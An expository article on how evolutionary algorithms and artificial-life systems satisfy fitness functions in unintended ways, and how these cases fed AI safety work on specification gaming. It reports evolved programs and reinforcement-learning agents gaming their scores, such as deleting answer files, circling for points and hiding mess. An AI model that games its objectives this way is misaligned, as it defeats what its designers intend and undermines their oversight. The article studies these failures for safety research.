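# What artificial life and evolutionary computation learned about surprising results of optimization

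## Evolutionary algorithms and the people who built them

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by variation and selection. A program generates many candidate solutions, copies the better ones, alters the copies at random and repeats the process. Artificial life is a neighbouring field whose researchers build life-like processes, including evolution, in computers and other artificial media. Since the 1990s, people in both fields have seen evolved programs, circuits, robots and digital organisms satisfy a stated goal in ways that nobody intended. These stories spread by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). AI safety researchers now see the same problem in systems that learn by other methods, so the older cases are still relevant.

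Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition. Evolution therefore does not need living matter. A computer can meet all three conditions by copying data, changing the copies at random, and applying any rule that lets some copies outlast others.

### The loop

The simplest version in common use is the genetic algorithm. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, sets it out roughly as follows, for candidate solutions that take the form of strings of ones and zeros:

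1. Generate a population of strings at random.
2. Give each string a score. The rule that computes the score is the fitness function.
3. Draw two parents at random, with better odds for strings that have higher scores. The same string can be a parent more than once.
4. With some fixed probability (0.7 in Mitchell's example), cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails. This is recombination, or crossover. Otherwise just copy the parents.
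5. Flip each bit of the offspring with a very small probability, such as 0.001. This is mutation.
6. When there are as many offspring as there were strings to begin with, throw away the old population and go back to step 2.

One pass through the loop is a generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Programmers vary almost every detail. Some leave out crossover, and some delete the worse half of the population and duplicate the rest.

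### Two generations by hand

Mitchell works through one generation with four strings of eight bits, where a string's fitness is the number of ones in it. The problem is small enough to check on paper, though solving it doesn't require evolution. The table extends the example to a second generation.

| Start | Ones | After generation 1 | Ones | After generation 2 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
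| 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 | 10111110 | 6 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 | 01100000 | 2 |
| 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | | 4.5 |

The starting average fitness is 3. Under the selection rule in this example, the expected number of times a string is chosen as a parent is its fitness divided by the average, which gives two for 11101110 and one third for 00100000. The actual draws are random, and here they pair 11101110 first with 00110100 and then with 00100000, which has a single one, passing over the string with two ones.

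The first pair swaps tails after the first bit and produces 10110100 and 01101110. The second pair does not cross over, so its offspring are copies of the parents. Mutation then changes 10110100 to 10110000 and the copy of 11101110 to 01101110. Both mutations lower fitness, and the population loses its best string, but average fitness still rises to 3.5.

For the second generation, suppose the draws pair 01101110 with 10110000, and then two copies of 01101110 with each other. The first pair swaps tails after the fourth bit, which gives 10111110, with six ones, and 01100000, with two. Swapping tails between the identical strings changes nothing. Suppose also that no mutation occurs. This is the usual case, because each of the 32 bits has a one in a thousand chance of mutating, so a mutation occurs in about one generation out of 32.

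Crossover did not increase the number of ones here. The first pair of parents had eight ones between them, and so do their children. The average went up because strings with many ones were parents more often, while crossover gathered ones from different strings into the same string. All four starting strings end in zero, so selection and crossover alone cannot produce a string of eight ones. That takes a mutation in the last bit, which at these rates will happen in one of the four strings about once in 250 generations, and the mutated string may then not be selected as a parent. Larger populations are less likely to start with a zero in the same position in every string, and Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 as the usual size.

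### Selection with and without a score

A line of code counts the ones in each of the strings above, and that count determines how much the string reproduces. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, call a fitness function of this kind "exogenous", meaning that the programmer supplies it from outside before the run starts. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals mate. In their example, a program measures how far a legged robot walks under each candidate controller before falling, and breeds from the controllers that got farthest. Most engineering work with evolution uses an exogenous fitness function.

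Much of artificial life has no such line of code. Mitchell and Forrest describe a world built by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which simulated agents move about a grid among food, predators and hiding places. Agents gain energy by eating. They die if their energy runs too low or a predator catches them, and if they have enough energy, they copy their genomes with mutations. The program doesn't rank the agents. Fitness is "endogenous", determined by how many descendants an agent leaves. Other digital worlds, of which Tierra is the best known, go further by making each organism a program that copies its own code and competes with the others for processor time and memory.

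The distinction affects what can go wrong. A programmer who writes an explicit score may state the goal badly. A world without a score has no stated goal, but somebody still wrote the rules for eating, copying and dying, and organisms may evolve to exploit those rules in ways that person never imagined. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, since the designer of a digital world also decides how much energy food provides.

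### Genotype, phenotype and landscape

In the example with the ones, the program copies and scores the same string, but usually what it copies differs from what it scores. The genotype is the stored description that the program copies and mutates, and the phenotype is the body, program or behaviour that the description produces. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, illustrates this with a robot that must get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (10 is forward, 00 backward, 01 left and 11 right), so the genotype is a string of 200 bits. The phenotype is the path the robot takes. Its fitness depends only on where the path ends, and is higher the closer that point is to the exit.

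Mutation acts on the string, but the score depends on the path, and a small change to the string can cause a large change in the path. Flipping the first bit of a string that begins with 10 makes the robot start by going backward, which shifts the rest of its path, while flipping a bit near the end barely changes the path. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, warn that a complicated translation from genotype to phenotype can make a problem substantially harder to search.

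A fitness landscape is the set of all possible genotypes and their fitnesses, arranged so that genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours and height represents fitness. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the metaphor in 1932, and Dietrich and Skipper report that it is often ranked among the most famous in biology. Mitchell gives a small example using two-bit strings: 00 has fitness 0.7, 01 has 1.0, 10 has 0.1 and 11 has 0. Each string has two neighbours. From 10, the only step uphill leads to 00, and from there the only step uphill leads to 01, the highest point.

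A local peak is a genotype whose fitness any single mutation would lower. The landscape for counting ones has only one peak, the string of all ones, because flipping a zero in any other string raises the score. Other landscapes are rugged, with many local peaks, or deceptive, with uphill steps that lead away from the best solution. Mitchell points out that the landscape picture is limited because it gives each genotype a fixed fitness, whereas an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so in a living population the landscape changes as the population does.

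### Who the researchers were

Several people came up with evolutionary algorithms independently. In the 1950s, a few biologists were simulating evolution on computers, and a few engineers were trying it as a way to optimise designs. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed for almost three decades, which Bäck and colleagues attribute to weak computers and faults in the early methods.

Evolution strategies began in Berlin, and Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, credits them to Ingo Rechenberg in 1964 and Hans-Paul Schwefel in 1965. Rechenberg wanted to improve airfoils and similar devices, so each candidate was a list of real numbers. The first version had one parent and one child. Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*, write it as x′ = x + σ·N(0, I), where the child x′ is made by adding a random, normally distributed step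 of typical size σ to each number in the parent's list x. The child replaces the parent if it does at least as well. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel had begun in 1962 to evolve small abstract machines that predict the next symbol in a sequence, as a route to artificial intelligence. He called this evolutionary programming.

John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan. His *Genetic Algorithms* dates the technique to the mid-1960s, and he published a book on it in 1975. He was more interested in how adaptation works in nature than in solving any particular problem. In the early 1990s, John Koza did the most to establish genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Each candidate program is a tree of expressions, and crossover swaps branches between trees.

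These groups had conferences from 1985 on, but had little contact with one another until the early 1990s, when "evolutionary computation" became a name for all of them. Two specialised communities also formed in that decade. Researchers in evolutionary robotics, a term Mitchell and Forrest were already using in 1993, evolve the controllers of robots and sometimes their bodies. Researchers in evolvable hardware evolve electronic circuits. Both fields can produce physical devices, which have to work outside the simulation.

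Christopher Langton named artificial life and organised the first workshop on it at Los Alamos in 1987, according to Edge's *Christopher G. Langton*. The field's roots are older and include the self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper. Langton's *Artificial Life* describes a biology of "life-as-it-could-be", which builds living systems to learn what life in general requires, since life on Earth is a single example. Langton adds that researchers in the field care more about a system's continuing behaviour than about any solution it reaches. An unplanned result is more useful to someone who set up a digital world to see what would happen than to an engineer who wanted an airfoil.

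### How an algorithm can surprise its author

A genetic algorithm can surprise its author, even though the code fits on a page and the author has read every line. Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They explain such surprises with a result from theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. As background, Langton cites Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell by inspection whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The best such a procedure can do is run the program and watch. Later work extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of a program's future behaviour.

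The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers all programs at once, with no limit on how long they run. A genetic algorithm that is set to stop after 500 generations will stop, and anyone who knows its random seed can find out exactly what it will produce by running it. The programmer can't foresee the result mostly because there are too many candidates. Mitchell's robot has 2^200 possible strings, about 1.6 × 10^60. Its programmer can write a one-line rule for scoring any of them, but needs the search because there is no way to list the ones that score best.

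Langton distinguishes between describing a machine and describing the behaviour one wants from it, and argues that trial and error is the only general method for getting from the second description to the first. In evolutionary computation, a fitness function describes the wanted behaviour, and evolution is the trial and error. People, meanwhile, base their expectations on the few solutions they would have thought of themselves. For Holland, one attraction of the method was that it could breed programs that work "even when no person can fully understand their structure".

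Surprise depends on the experimenter as well as the result, which makes it awkward as evidence. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Many evolved tricks look obvious once someone has explained them.

### Scores and goals

An example in Holland's article incidentally shows how a program can score well without achieving its goal. Holland writes that bad programs are easy to weed out: if a program is supposed to sort numbers into ascending order, one need only check that each number in its output is larger than the one before. But a program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 passes that check, as does one that prints nothing.

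Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is getting a high score without achieving what the designer wanted. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sorting check shows why. When people write programs in good faith, ascending output is a reliable sign of sorting, because hardly anybody would produce it any other way. Selection rewards any program that passes the check, and random variation is likely to produce one that prints nothing before one that sorts, because the empty-output program is far shorter. The check was flawed from the start, but the flaw did not matter until an algorithm began searching for any program that would pass.

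Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. Many of their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a single system learns by trial and error during its lifetime as rewarded actions become more likely. Evolution instead changes a population over generations by copying some members and not others.

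## How the surprises were recorded and how alignment researchers heard of them

Before the 2018 collection, researchers mostly told these stories in their own groups and at conferences, often as comic relief in talks. But Lehman and colleagues cite four earlier publications that reported unexpected results, including a 1999 paper on seismic data, *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*. Engineers who evolved circuits also wrote papers about their oddities, because the strange circuit was the finding. Bird and Layzell named theirs in the title of *The Evolved Radio*. The circuit papers became important later because alignment researchers could cite them.

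### Collecting the stories

The collection grew out of a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski had made in a Michigan State University laboratory more than ten years earlier. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the work and sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. Everyone behind an accepted story became a co-author, an arrangement they took from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on a previous paper. They received 90 submissions. The first preprint, from March 2018, has 27 anecdotes. The version that the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020 has 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers.

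The organisers found that the anecdotes fell into four rough categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. The 2018 preprint calls this "selection gone wild".
- **Unintended debugging:** evolved solutions exploit a bug in the software or hardware that nobody had noticed.
- **Exceeded experimenter expectations:** evolution finds something better than the experimenter thought it would.
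- **Convergence with biology:** digital organisms arrive at something that also exists in nature, such as the parasites that appeared in Tierra.

Some stories fit more than one category. In one, an evolved program got a perfect score by deleting the files that held the correct answers. Lehman and colleagues put it under misspecified fitness functions, but the fault was in the test code, so it could just as well go under debugging.

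### Why so few reached print

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why these surprises were rarely published. Surprise is a personal experience, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result usually had nothing to do with the research question or got in its way. Papers also conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often penalize authors who do otherwise.

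Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds that a badly chosen fitness function can look like the experimenter's own failure. Such mistakes also tend to appear early, while the experimenter is still adjusting the set-up, and to be gone by the time there is something to publish.

Useful findings can disappear in the same way. Antoine Frénoy, a master's student, noticed a pattern in some digital genomes and took it for an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting pointed out that the same thing, overlapping genes, exists in nature.

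Someone who learns the field from its journals will therefore get the impression that people write a fitness function, run it and get what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues warn newcomers to expect several failed attempts, and advise them to think like an adversary, looking for ways a candidate could exploit the set-up, and to watch what the evolved solutions do instead of relying on their scores.

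### How far to trust the collection

The collection is good evidence that such surprises happen, but weak evidence of how often. The people who ran the experiments gave the accounts under their own names, and the organisers say the accounts were fact-checked. Many of the results were also reported in technical papers. The collection has several well-documented cases of an evolved program passing a test without doing its job, and one is enough to prove that this can happen.

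The article can't show how often surprises happen. The organisers asked for surprising stories and picked what they call a "greatest hits" from the replies, and nobody sent in the runs where evolution did what everyone expected. The 90 submissions could have come from a field that had run a thousand experiments or a million. Some stories are also lost when researchers retire, which makes surprises look rarer than they were.

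Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of examples that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". The variety gives this some support, because one bad simulator or one careless laboratory is unlikely to explain all the examples. But their number means very little without the total number of experiments to compare it with.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" brings up hindsight bias to ask for leniency towards experimenters who missed something that now looks obvious. The paper expresses confidence that experimenters can report their own surprise accurately. That is less clear for the older stories. Karl Sims's virtual creatures date from 1994, and an anecdote told for more than twenty years has probably been embellished a little. Fortunately, alignment researchers need the surprise less than the rest of the story. If a creature got a high score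 for speed by falling over, the score failed to measure what the experimenter wanted, whether or not anybody expected it.

Lehman and colleagues proposed surveying practitioners to find out how common surprise is, and suggested comparing their answers with physiological signals recorded while they work. Nobody seems to have carried out the survey. The closest thing is *Identifying Properties of Real-World Optimisation Problems through a Questionnaire* (2020), in which members of the evolutionary computation community asked researchers and practitioners about the properties of the problems they face, but not about surprise. The questionnaire's designers warn that their own background may have biased both the questions and the audience they reached, and a survey of surprise could easily have the same weakness.

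### From evolved circuits to reward hacking

A few of the stories had reached people concerned with AI risk before the collection appeared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom alludes to Bird and Layzell's circuit in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes two examples of evolved circuits from Bostrom and links to Bird and Layzell's paper.

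In the technical research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems. One of the five is reward hacking. As evidence that it happens, they write that genetic algorithms often produce "unexpected but formally correct solutions", and cite the circuit work of Bird and Layzell and the earlier work of Adrian Thompson.

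Those two are the only works among the paper's 170 references that are about evolved systems gaming their task. A third reference, on images that fool neural networks, has a less obvious link to the field. Lehman notes that an evolutionary method found the images. The rest of the discussion of reward hacking draws on other disciplines. Goodhart's law comes from economics. Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, comes from theoretical work on reinforcement learning, and the examples of feedback loops come from research on ad placement.

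Amodei and colleagues remark that less prior work exists on wrong objective functions than on some of the other problems they discuss. That was a fair description of the literature, but evolutionary researchers had been dealing with wrong objective functions since the 1990s and had mostly not written it down.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues argue that examples of bad objectives from so many domains point to general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and a different designer using the same kind of sensor would face the same problem. Researchers had kept quiet about such failures because they saw each one as a single designer's lack of competence, to be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. If Amodei and colleagues are right, a failed fitness function is worth reporting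 because it may reveal a cause that affects other people's systems.

Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the taxonomy as "commonly cited". The evolved radio also remained in use as an example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, opens with examples of proxies that led to unintended outcomes, including the radio and a boat.

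### The boat race

The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a racing game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

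The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. In OpenAI's account, however, the target points were the game's own score rather than an added hint. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the added rewards are potential-based. In the simplest case, a potential-based reward for moving from state s to state s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a number that depends only on the state.

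Suppose Φ were the boat's distance along the course. The boat would gain points for moving forward and lose the same number for moving back, so every full circle would add up to zero. Points for hitting targets don't cancel this way, so the boat can return to the same place with a higher total again and again until the episode ends.

Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer what racing games usually reward, though they point out that this inference could go wrong. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might give the penalty too little weight in a game where more was at stake.

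### Krakovna's list

By 2018 several people were keeping lists of such cases. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged them into one master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), and anyone can propose additions through a form. Its definition of specification gaming explicitly includes evolutionary algorithms "gaming the fitness function", as well as reinforcement learning agents that hack their reward. The list covers only behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

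*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list whose newest entry dates from 2021, has 62 entries. Of these, 25 come from evolution or artificial life, and 14 of the 25 credit Lehman and colleagues. The evolutionary share is much higher among the old cases:

| Date of original source | Evolution or artificial life | Other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 2010 or later, or undated | 14 | 32 | 46 |
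| All | 25 | 37 | 62 |

Three of the five other early cases come from reinforcement learning. The remaining two are about Eurisko, a game-playing program from the early 1980s.

Evolution supplies most of the older examples in the record that alignment researchers have kept. The proportion of evolutionary cases doesn't show which method games its objectives more often, because it depends on who sent in examples. The list would have fewer evolutionary cases if Lehman and colleagues had not recently collected some. The evidence also varies in quality, with some entries resting on journal articles and others on a tweet, a Hacker News comment or a YouTube video.

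### The five problems applied to evolution

A year after the collection's first preprint, its lead author, Lehman, applied the five AI safety problems from Amodei and colleagues to evolutionary computation. He kept their running example of a robot that cleans an office and asked what each problem would look like if evolution had produced the robot's controller.

| Problem | With an evolved cleaning robot | Related work in evolutionary computation |
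|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It gets where it should go but breaks a vase on the way | Interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents |
| Reward hacking | It makes new messes so that it can clean them up | Interactive evolution, human demonstrations and advice |
| Scalable oversight | A proper inspection costs too much, so a quick glance decides fitness, and the robot hides the mess under a rug | Surrogate models, which learn to predict an expensive score |
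| Safe exploration | A mutated copy of a safe controller damages the robot | Ways to make genomes more robust to mutation |
| Distributional shift | It meets situations unlike those it evolved in | Evolution in changing environments, and evolved ability to learn |

Lehman argues that evolutionary researchers had rarely encountered most of these problems because their experimental designs ruled them out. A typical simulated robot moves through an enclosure that holds only walls and the few objects its task requires, so there is nothing else, such as a vase, for it to break. Experimenters who move a controller to a physical robot often make the real room just as bare and closely watch the test, which they may run only once. Many evolutionary robotics researchers also test a controller in the same conditions it evolved in, so they don't find out how it would behave elsewhere.

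Reward hacking is the exception, since a bare simulation doesn't prevent it. Lehman writes that nearly everyone in the field has encountered it. The usual remedy is to patch the fitness function and run evolution again, which may uncover another exploit. In a simulation, each failure uses some time and computing power. If evolution takes place on physical robots or among people, a failed attempt can do real damage, so trial and error is no longer a safe way to find a good fitness function.

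Lehman also thinks evolutionary methods could help with the safety of other systems. Quality diversity algorithms search for many solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. They could also search for many different situations in which a trained system fails, much as evolved images exposed the mistakes of image classifiers. Lehman leaves open whether safety agendas written for systems that optimise an explicit objective would suit open-ended evolution, which may have no such objective. The chapter is a research proposal with no new experiments, and many of its suggestions are for benchmarks that somebody should build.

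### Inherited, rediscovered or overlooked

Alignment researchers took some ideas from these fields, but finding out how much they took requires checking each idea separately. An idea is *inherited* if an alignment text cites evolutionary computation or artificial life for it, *rediscovered* if an alignment text has the same idea without such a citation, and *overlooked* if a search of the alignment literature finds little trace of it.

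By this test the evolved circuits are an inherited example, since Amodei and colleagues cite the original papers. They also propose turning the reward function into an agent that looks for cases where the system expects a high reward and a human would give a low one. They compare this with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, but don't mention coevolution, in which tests can evolve against the solutions they judge. Alignment researchers can therefore inherit an example from evolutionary computation and rediscover a remedy in the same paper.

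The boat race is harder to classify. The post about it doesn't name any evolutionary work, so on its own it would count as a rediscovery. But Dario Amodei had co-written the paper that cites the circuits only six months earlier, and the post refers readers to that paper. The missing citation is therefore weak evidence that he didn't know about the evolutionary work.

Alignment researchers may already have had the idea, and they could have got it without evolutionary computation. Reinforcement learning had its own cases. Krakovna's list includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that circled its goal because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal and didn't penalise moving away. It also includes a soccer robot from 1999 that vibrated against the ball because it was rewarded for touching it. Economists had Goodhart's law and the principal–agent problem, which concerns how to pay someone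 who may not share the payer's aims. Lehman also cites colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and people began to farm rats. Someone who knew any of these could have predicted the boat's behaviour without knowing about genetic algorithms.

"Overlooked" is the least secure of the three labels because it is based on not finding something. The two literatures use different words for similar things, such as "fitness function" and "reward function", and sometimes use one word in two senses. Evolutionary researchers use "deception" for a property of a fitness landscape, while in alignment research it usually means that an AI system misleads people. A search for the word alone would find many alignment papers, but few about fitness landscapes.

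## Fitness functions that reward the wrong thing

Lehman and colleagues think misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common reason digital evolution surprises people. Part of their explanation is that exploiting a loophole in the score is often "functionally simpler" than doing the task.

### Why the loophole usually comes first

Random mutation produces small changes far more often than large ones. At the rate in Mitchell's example, about one offspring in a thousand gets a particular mutation, and about one in a million gets two particular mutations together. If a trick takes one mutation and the intended solution takes two that are each harmful alone, the trick will appear about a thousand times as often.

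Evolution can build complicated things when every step towards them raises the score. With many loopholes, a slightly better version of the trick scores slightly higher, whereas half of the intended solution may score nothing. Once a trick has spread through the population, anything new has to compete with it, and the algorithm probably won't copy a clumsy first attempt at the intended behaviour if it scores lower than the well-developed cheats.

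This is only a tendency, because sometimes the intended solution is also the simplest one.

### Karl Sims's falling creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Their bodies and controllers evolved together.

Each genotype was a set of nodes with arrows between them. A node specified a block's dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far that joint could bend. An arrow gave the position, angle and scale at which to attach the next block. To build the body, the program started at a root node and followed the arrows. Two arrows to the same node produced two copies of a limb. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of segments, up to a limit stored in the node.

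Nodes also contained small control networks. Sensors measured joint angles and contact with other surfaces. Simple functions, such as sums, sine waves and memories, turned those measurements into forces on the joints. The program copied a block's network along with the block, so every copy of a leg had its own controller.

Sims typically used a population of 300. The best fifth survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other places. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

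For movement on land, fitness was a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the early runs produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over. Some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

Simple mechanics explains why growing tall and falling over scored well. If a uniform pole of height *h* tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by *h*/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of *h*/20, so a pole 20 metres tall averages one metre per second, and doubling the height doubles the score. Height was a single number in the genotype, and mutation changed numbers roughly in proportion to their size, so taller creatures could gain more height from a single mutation.

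A creature can fall without a working controller, but walking requires at least a limb of a useful shape, a rhythmic signal, and a connection that carries the signal to the right joint. If any one of these is missing, the creature can't walk any distance.

Sims fixed this by changing the trial without changing the score. The simulator first ran with no friction and no joint forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so tall creatures fell over before their speed was measured. In later runs, some creatures crawled like inchworms, hopped or used legs, and many just shuffled or rocked themselves forward, all of which Sims counted as walking.

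The score for swimming had similar safeguards. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles gained little credit. It also gave extra weight to speed near the end of the trial, so one big push at the start was not enough.

These creatures are better documented than most of the old stories because Sims described the settling period at the time. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also mentions a video of outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating". Some of the cheats exploited errors in the simulated physics, which is a different problem from a badly chosen score.

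### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah later bred block creatures in another simulator to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. That height included the centre of gravity's starting height, so a creature could score well by being tall, without jumping. The typical result was a creature about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few runs produced a tall tower that stood still.

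Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better.

When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw them flipping over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah had meant to reward leaving the ground, but this score rewarded turning upside down.

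The table compares Krcah's two scores with two alternatives. The last is the score Sims had used for jumping, if "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment.

| Score | Motionless tower | Pole that flips over | Folded body that stands up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity (Krcah's first) | High | High | High |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest (Krcah's second) | Zero | High | Usually low |
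| Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | Zero | Close to zero | High |
| Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at the time | Zero | Close to zero | Zero |

Subtracting the starting height stops both of the cheats that Krcah saw, but it would also reward a creature that starts folded up and then stands. The last score is worded almost the same as Krcah's second, but it can be high only if the whole body is off the ground.

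### Knowledge that nobody had written down

Sims and Krcah could see what was wrong by looking at their creatures, because anyone can tell falling from walking. In other cases, only a specialist could recognise a bad result, and the fitness function did not include the criteria the specialist used.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow, ball-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an algorithm searched for arrangements that had low energy according to the model. The best-scoring arrangement put every atom at the same point. The physicists probably never thought to forbid this, because no physicist would propose it. They corrected the model and tried again, but the algorithm found another arrangement that scored very well and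 broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Marc Schoenauer's example comes from geophysics. Geologists set off controlled explosions and use the echoes to infer what lies underground. In *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (1999), Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues evolved underground layouts and scored them with a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align. The resulting layouts scored very well but were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert judged that they could not be taken for a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

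The criterion had presumably worked for geologists because they applied it only to layouts they would consider. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* concludes that experts rely on common-sense assumptions that an evolutionary algorithm must be given explicitly. A later seismic method, described in *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, includes some of these assumptions, for example that waves travel faster at greater depth and that their speed changes slowly along a layer. Including them also made the search faster.

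The lens case used a design problem that experts had tackled at a 1990 conference. According to Lehman and colleagues, an evolved design met the formal specification and was twice as good as the best earlier ones, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Thibault, Gagné and two colleagues, in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (2005), call their evolved designs for the same problem only slightly better than the experts'. They don't mention such a lens, though all four also co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection. The two accounts may describe different runs.

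Thibault and colleagues also describe a camera lens that an expert spent about 40 hours designing for a client. An evolutionary algorithm then designed a lens to the same specification. Such designs are judged by how small a spot they focus light into, and by that measure the evolved lens was better by a factor of almost two, assuming perfect manufacturing. Thibault and colleagues then simulated small manufacturing errors in 20 randomly imperfect copies of each lens.

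| | Expert's lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in spot size | 300% | 850% |
| Increase from the single most damaging error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Half of the copies would have a spot smaller than | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| 90% of the copies would have a spot smaller than | 32 µm | 63 µm |

Twenty copies is a small sample, but the gap is large, and the evolved lens loses its advantage once it is manufactured. The score did not include sensitivity to manufacturing errors. The expert relied on experience to avoid sensitive shapes, and Thibault and colleagues describe that experience as "difficult to put into numbers". A client would reject a 20-metre lens but might have accepted this one, because its flaw is harder to notice.

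Researchers can include some expert knowledge in the fitness function. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) made estimated cost a second objective and found designs that would be significantly cheaper than the experts' for a given quality.

### Patching the score

The usual remedy is to patch the set-up and run evolution again, which had mixed results in these cases. The settling period stopped Sims's creatures from scoring by falling over, but Krcah's patch opened a new loophole, and the physicists gave up after two rounds. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers get better at predicting exploits with experience, but that even veterans get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

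Patching works only if somebody notices the problem. Krcah's tenfold improvement was large enough to make anyone suspicious, but a creature that scored 10% higher through a subtler trick might have been reported as a good jumper. The fragile lens looked fine until Thibault and colleagues ran a separate test.

It is also hard to know when to stop revising a fitness function. If a run ends with creatures that really walk, the search did not find a higher-scoring loophole in the time it had. The same fitness function might still fail with a larger population or a longer run.

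Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory have the same problem. Measuring the property they want is often impractical, so they select for something easier to measure. Lehman and colleagues quote "you get what you select for" as the first rule of that field.

### A formal account of why patches move the problem

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of reward hacking in AI systems. They assume that the quality of work has several dimensions, that the evaluation measures only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. They also assume that more effort on a dimension always improves it, but with diminishing returns.

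Let *w* be how much the designer values a dimension and *r* how much the evaluation rewards it. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if a measured dimension had the weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* and an unmeasured one had the weight (1 − *λ*)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than the designer would want, and normally get less.

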